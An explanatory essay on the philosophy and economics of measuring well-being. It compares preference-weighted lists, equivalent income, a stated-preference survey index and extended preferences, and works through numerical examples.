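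Suppose Ruth and Ben both score 8 out of 10 for friendship and 4 for knowledge. Ruth gives friendship 70 per cent of the weight, so her total is 6.8. Ben gives it 30 per cent, so his is 5.2. They have the same goods, but Ruth has more of the one she cares about most. The calculation also gives everyone 100 per cent to distribute, an assumption that comes from neither Ruth nor Ben. Somebody who cares passionately about both goods therefore gets no more total weight than somebody who is nearly indifferent to both.

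### When a weighted list is a hybrid theory

Adler and Decancq call a measure preference-based if it satisfies the *Deference Principle*, which requires that one set of circumstances score at least as high for a person as a second exactly when she likes the first at least as much. They allow us to correct her preferences for misinformation and inconsistency before applying the principle. A weighted list can satisfy it by covering everything people want for themselves and using weights that reproduce each person's own ranking. The list is then only a way of measuring preference satisfaction. Its shared items let us compare people without overruling anyone's preferences about her own life.

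Now suppose that friendship must get at least half the weight, whatever a person wants. Ben could swap his present life for one with 5 for friendship and 6 for knowledge. By his own weights, this raises his total from 5.2 to 5.7, so he prefers it. With equal weights, his total falls from 6 to 5.5. If we say he would be worse off, we are using a hybrid theory, since his preferences still count but the value of friendship can outweigh them.

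Leaving things off the list is harder to classify because we have to know why the researchers did it. If they leave out sea glass to keep the survey short, they are only approximating Ruth's preferences. If they leave it out because they think it isn't worth wanting, they are filtering preferences by worth, even though the survey could be identical.

### Equivalent income

Economists have a method that avoids asking people for percentage weights. They choose a reference level for everything other than income, such as full health, and ask what income, combined with that level, a person would find exactly as good as her present situation. This is her *equivalent income*.

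| | Income | Would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Leo | 24,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |

Maya is ill and has an income of 30,000, which she finds exactly as good as being healthy on 20,000. Leo is just as ill and has an income of 24,000, which he finds exactly as good as being healthy on 22,000. If we assume that a healthy person with more money is better off than a healthy person with less, Leo is better off than Maya, although he is poorer.

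Leo's lower income can't fully explain why he offers so little. If he and Maya had the same preferences, both would rather be ill on 30,000 than ill on 24,000, so Maya's situation would have to match a higher healthy income than Leo's. The method ranks Leo higher only because he minds the illness less. He may mind it less because he has adapted to it, in which case the calculation has the same problem as any other that relies on adaptive preferences.

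Subtracting a fixed objective amount for poor health, say 5,000, lowers Maya's score to 15,000 and Leo's to 17,000. Their order stays the same, but the deduction changes how they compare with healthy people. Kim, who is healthy and earns 21,000, moves from between them to above both. Leo would rather stay ill on 24,000 than be healthy on Kim's income, but the new measure ranks the healthy life higher for him. It therefore violates the Deference Principle and gives us a hybrid theory.

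Adding the cost may count the same harm twice, because the 10,000 Maya would pay may already reflect everything that is bad about her illness. We could instead value the loss from illness as a weighted average, with weight *p* on what the person would pay and the remaining weight on a figure that is the same for everyone. The common figure cancels out when we compare Maya with Leo. She has 6,000 more income, and her loss is larger by 8,000 × *p*, so she is better off whenever *p* is less than three-quarters. Giving the two valuations equal weight would therefore reverse the original verdict.

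The choice of reference level can also reverse the ranking. If we use Maya and Leo's present illness as the reference, neither has to give up any income to reach it, so their equivalent incomes are their actual incomes, 30,000 and 24,000. Adler and Decancq accept that choosing the reference is a moral judgement. They report that Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert argue for full health because it seems right to compare healthy people's incomes without asking how much each would pay to avoid illness. That is plausible, but somebody who thinks preferences about health matter just as much among the healthy could reject it, and we can't settle the question by looking at Maya's and Leo's preferences.

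Some people will find the original verdict unacceptable because Maya has at least as much of everything on the list as Leo and more of one thing. They might propose a *dominance* principle, on which anyone in that position is better off. But Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved that this principle generally conflicts with respecting preferences, and we can see why from the same two people:

- Leo healthy on 21,100 is better off than Maya healthy on 21,000, by dominance.
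- Maya healthy on 21,000 is better off than Maya ill on 25,000, because she prefers it.
- Maya ill on 25,000 is better off than Leo ill on 24,000, by dominance.
- Leo ill on 24,000 is better off than Leo healthy on 21,100, because he prefers it.

These comparisons together imply that Leo, healthy on 21,100, is better off than himself, which is impossible. So anyone who lets people's own preferences rank their lives has to accept some results like the one about Maya and Leo. A hybrid theorist can accept fewer of them by giving preferences less weight, but she can keep dominance in full only by ignoring preferences altogether.

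### An index built from stated preferences

The most ambitious attempt to weight a long list of aspects of well-being by people's preferences is *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, published in the *American Economic Review*. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) wanted an index that governments could calculate from two surveys. One would ask people how much they have of each aspect. The economists carried out the other, which measured how much each aspect matters to people.

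In the working-paper version, Benjamin and colleagues list 136 aspects, drawn from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. Of these, 113 concern the respondent's own life and 23 concern society. A market-research firm recruited American adults online in December 2011. The sample was varied but not random, and the main analysis covers the 4,608 people who spent at least eight minutes on the survey.

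Each respondent faced 30 imaginary choices, including 11 about personal decisions. The two options in a choice differed over the next four years in only two, three, four or six aspects, which a computer picked at random. One option might offer somewhat better health, for instance, and the other somewhat more financial security. Respondents said whether they preferred an option slightly, somewhat or much. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated how far each aspect moved people's choices. These were some of the weights in personal decisions:

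| Aspect | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 | 1 |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 | 2 |
| Your health | 0.42 | 3 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 | 4 |
| Quality of your family relationships | 0.37 | 5 |
| Your financial security | 0.34 | 6 |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 | 11 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 | 92 |

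A weight of 0.46 means that changing an aspect from much higher in one option to much higher in the other moved the average answer by 46 per cent of the scale. Power over other people, social status and having a higher income than others ranked lowest, with weights near or below zero. When respondents instead voted on policies for the whole country, freedom from corruption and injustice had the largest weight, 0.39.

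These results suggest that happiness and life satisfaction, which governments often measure, leave out a good deal of what people want. But the index needs a list that includes everything people care about and counts nothing twice. Benjamin and colleagues made their list as long as they could to keep their own opinions out of it. Ruth's sea glass could still count only under a general item, such as enjoyment. The item with the largest weight, overall well-being, is also nearly the same as what the index is supposed to measure. The researchers included broad items like this deliberately, and the other weights barely changed when they left the broadest ones out of the personal choices.

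They also suggest a test for double counting. If people value an increase in two aspects together less than the sum of the values they give each increase separately, the aspects overlap, and an index should not include both unchanged. This test could detect an overlap between health and pleasure, for example, but dropping either would leave out something people want. It may also be hard to tell from the test whether aspects overlap in meaning or in effects. Somebody may want education partly because it leads to a higher income, although education and income are different things.

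Another difficulty is that the survey may screen out some of the preferences people act on. Benjamin and colleagues note that people facing abstract choices may report the preferences they would like to have, which may be why status scored so low, and that racist aims are mostly absent from the sources used for the survey's list. They think such "laundered" preferences may be a better guide to welfare than the ones people act on. But preferences can be laundered for different reasons, and we can't tell from the survey which applies. If people would lose interest in status after thinking it over, leaving it out fits an informed-preference theory. If they would still want it and we exclude it as unworthy, we need a hybrid theory. If they only want to make a good impression on the researchers, leaving it out is a mistake on either theory.

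The survey also captures preferences that have little to do with the respondent's own well-being, because it asked people which option they preferred rather than which would be better for them. Someone might choose to be a better person because she thinks she ought to, even if it makes her life harder. The weight of 0.40 for being moral and living by one's values may therefore partly measure how much people are willing to sacrifice.

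The weights also don't represent any particular person's preferences. To learn one respondent's relative weights for 113 aspects, we would need at least 112 numbers, but each respondent made only 11 personal choices. The main analysis therefore treats all the answers as if they came from a single person. Yet a sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among the rest. If we score an individual with the pooled weights, we judge her life partly by what other people want. Benjamin and colleagues say that governments shouldn't pool everyone like this, and suggest looking for groups with similar preferences. Smaller groups would help, but someone with unusual tastes would still be judged partly by what the rest of her group wants.

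Even complete survey data would not make the index comparable between people, because the index fixes only the ratios between each person's own weights. Multiplying all of Ruth's weights by ten would fit her choices equally well. The index is also most reliable for small changes, since her weights may shift if, for example, her health collapses. The researchers leave open how to combine different people's scores, though they mention expressing everything in dollars. That would give a common unit, but we would still have to decide whether a dollar's worth of benefit is the same amount of well-being for a rich person and a poor one.

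### Preferences about being someone else

Some theorists hope to get comparisons from preferences alone by considering a wider range of preferences. Ruth might prefer being herself, with her own tastes, at the shore to being Ben, with his tastes, in his office. These are called *extended* preferences, and the economist John Harsanyi began using them to compare people in the 1950s. Unlike ordinary preferences, they rank different people's lives in a single order. Greaves and Lederman see nothing incoherent in them. A man can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though he can't be either.

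Extended preferences are difficult to use for comparing people's well-being because people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought that we would all have the same ones if we described each life fully enough, including whatever caused the person's tastes. John Broome replies with the example of Olga, who values understanding more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and history than a banker with a banker's tastes and history, and Neil has the opposite preference. Describing what caused their tastes doesn't change what they now prefer.

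So we need to combine different people's extended preferences into one ranking. Greaves and Lederman argue that this leads to a trilemma, in which the problem we face depends on what we require of preferences before we count them.

Suppose we require only that preferences be consistent and based on ordinary information. Olga may then think so little of bankers' tastes that she would rather be Neil in an academic job he dislikes than Neil at the bank. If preferences like hers help to determine the ranking of well-being, it may conflict with Neil's preferences about his own life. We could rule out such conflicts, but then the ranking can be inconsistent. Imagine that Olga and Neil each prefer policy A to policy B for themselves. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. If the ranking respects both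 their preferences about their own lives and the unanimous preferences, it is circular. Olga under A is better off than Olga under B, who is better off than Neil under A, who is better off than Neil under B, who is better off than Olga under A.

We might instead require that if one life is at least as good as another, any rational and informed person likes it at least as much. This stops Olga from overruling Neil. But if rational people can still disagree widely about whose life is better, then whenever two of them rank a pair of lives in opposite orders, neither life is better and the two aren't equally good, so they are incomparable. In a population of millions, one rational person who thinks education is a curse would be enough to make an educated life incomparable with an otherwise identical uneducated one, and we could compare hardly any lives.

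The last option is to require that rational preferences exactly match the facts about who is better off, so that everyone would agree. However, those facts were supposed to depend on people's preferences, and now we need the facts to say which preferences are rational. Greaves and Lederman object that this makes the connection between preferences and well-being holistic and leaves it without a foundation.

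Adler avoids some of this by treating a preference for being one person rather than another as a judgement about who is better off. That is a natural reading, but it relies on beliefs about well-being without explaining what makes them true. A hybrid theorist has an easier reply, at least about education. If knowledge is objectively good, one dissenter doesn't make all comparisons of educated and uneducated lives impossible. But her theory also gives weight to wants that people have no particular reason to have. To say whether Ruth gains more from sea glass than Ben gains from his stamps, she needs a common measure of how much they want or enjoy these things, and a list of objective goods doesn't provide one.

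### A standard for public use

A government may need a standard of well-being that citizens with different values can accept more than it needs the true theory. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, sets two requirements for such a standard, each to be met as far as is reasonable. Each person should be able to recognise in it the things she wants for herself, weighted to reflect their importance to her. It should also avoid treating any one view of welfare as superior.

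To measure everyone's preference satisfaction, which seems ideal for this purpose, the government would have to choose between people's earlier and later values, as it would with Lina, who stopped wanting an education. Voorhoeve gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist. Paul's life scores 0.8 out of 1 by his present values, and being a successful banker with a banker's tastes would score only 0.3. If he became that banker, he would score his new life 1. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated Paul, so we can't dismiss either set of values on that ground.

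Voorhoeve's alternative is a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important. It would include developing one's abilities, family life and friendship, satisfying work, health, leisure, wealth, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that using the same list and weights for everyone doesn't fully respect each person's own view. Voorhoeve answers that preference satisfaction doesn't either, so the list may be the best we can do.

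Letting each person set the weights brings back Paul's problem. Suppose the list contains only creative work and wealth, each scored out of 10. An artist's life scores 8 for creative work and 2 for wealth, and a banker's life scores 2 and 9. Paul gives creative work 80 per cent of the weight as an artist, but would give it only 20 per cent as a banker.

| | Artist's life | Banker's life |
|---|---|---|
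| With his artist's weights | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| With his banker's weights | 3.2 | 7.6 |

The change takes Paul from 6.8 to 7.6 if we use the weights he would have in each life, but from 6.8 to 3.4 if we use his present weights. If we allowed the weights to vary only between 40 and 60 per cent, he would rise from 5.6 to 6.2 by the first method and fall from 5.6 to 4.8 by the second. The two answers would be closer together, but only because the weights would reflect less of what Paul cares about.

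For someone whose values are fairly stable, a preference-weighted list meets Voorhoeve's first requirement better than common weights do, as long as the list includes most of what she wants and the weights are her own, unlike Benjamin and colleagues' pooled weights. It can also come close to meeting the second requirement if people with very different values accept its items and anyone can give an item no weight. A minimum weight for health or friendship would break that neutrality, since it would count against people who care about neither. A hybrid theorist who believes that these goods benefit everyone therefore has to either build her view into the public standard and give up some neutrality, or accept a standard that she thinks will sometimes be wrong about who is better off.
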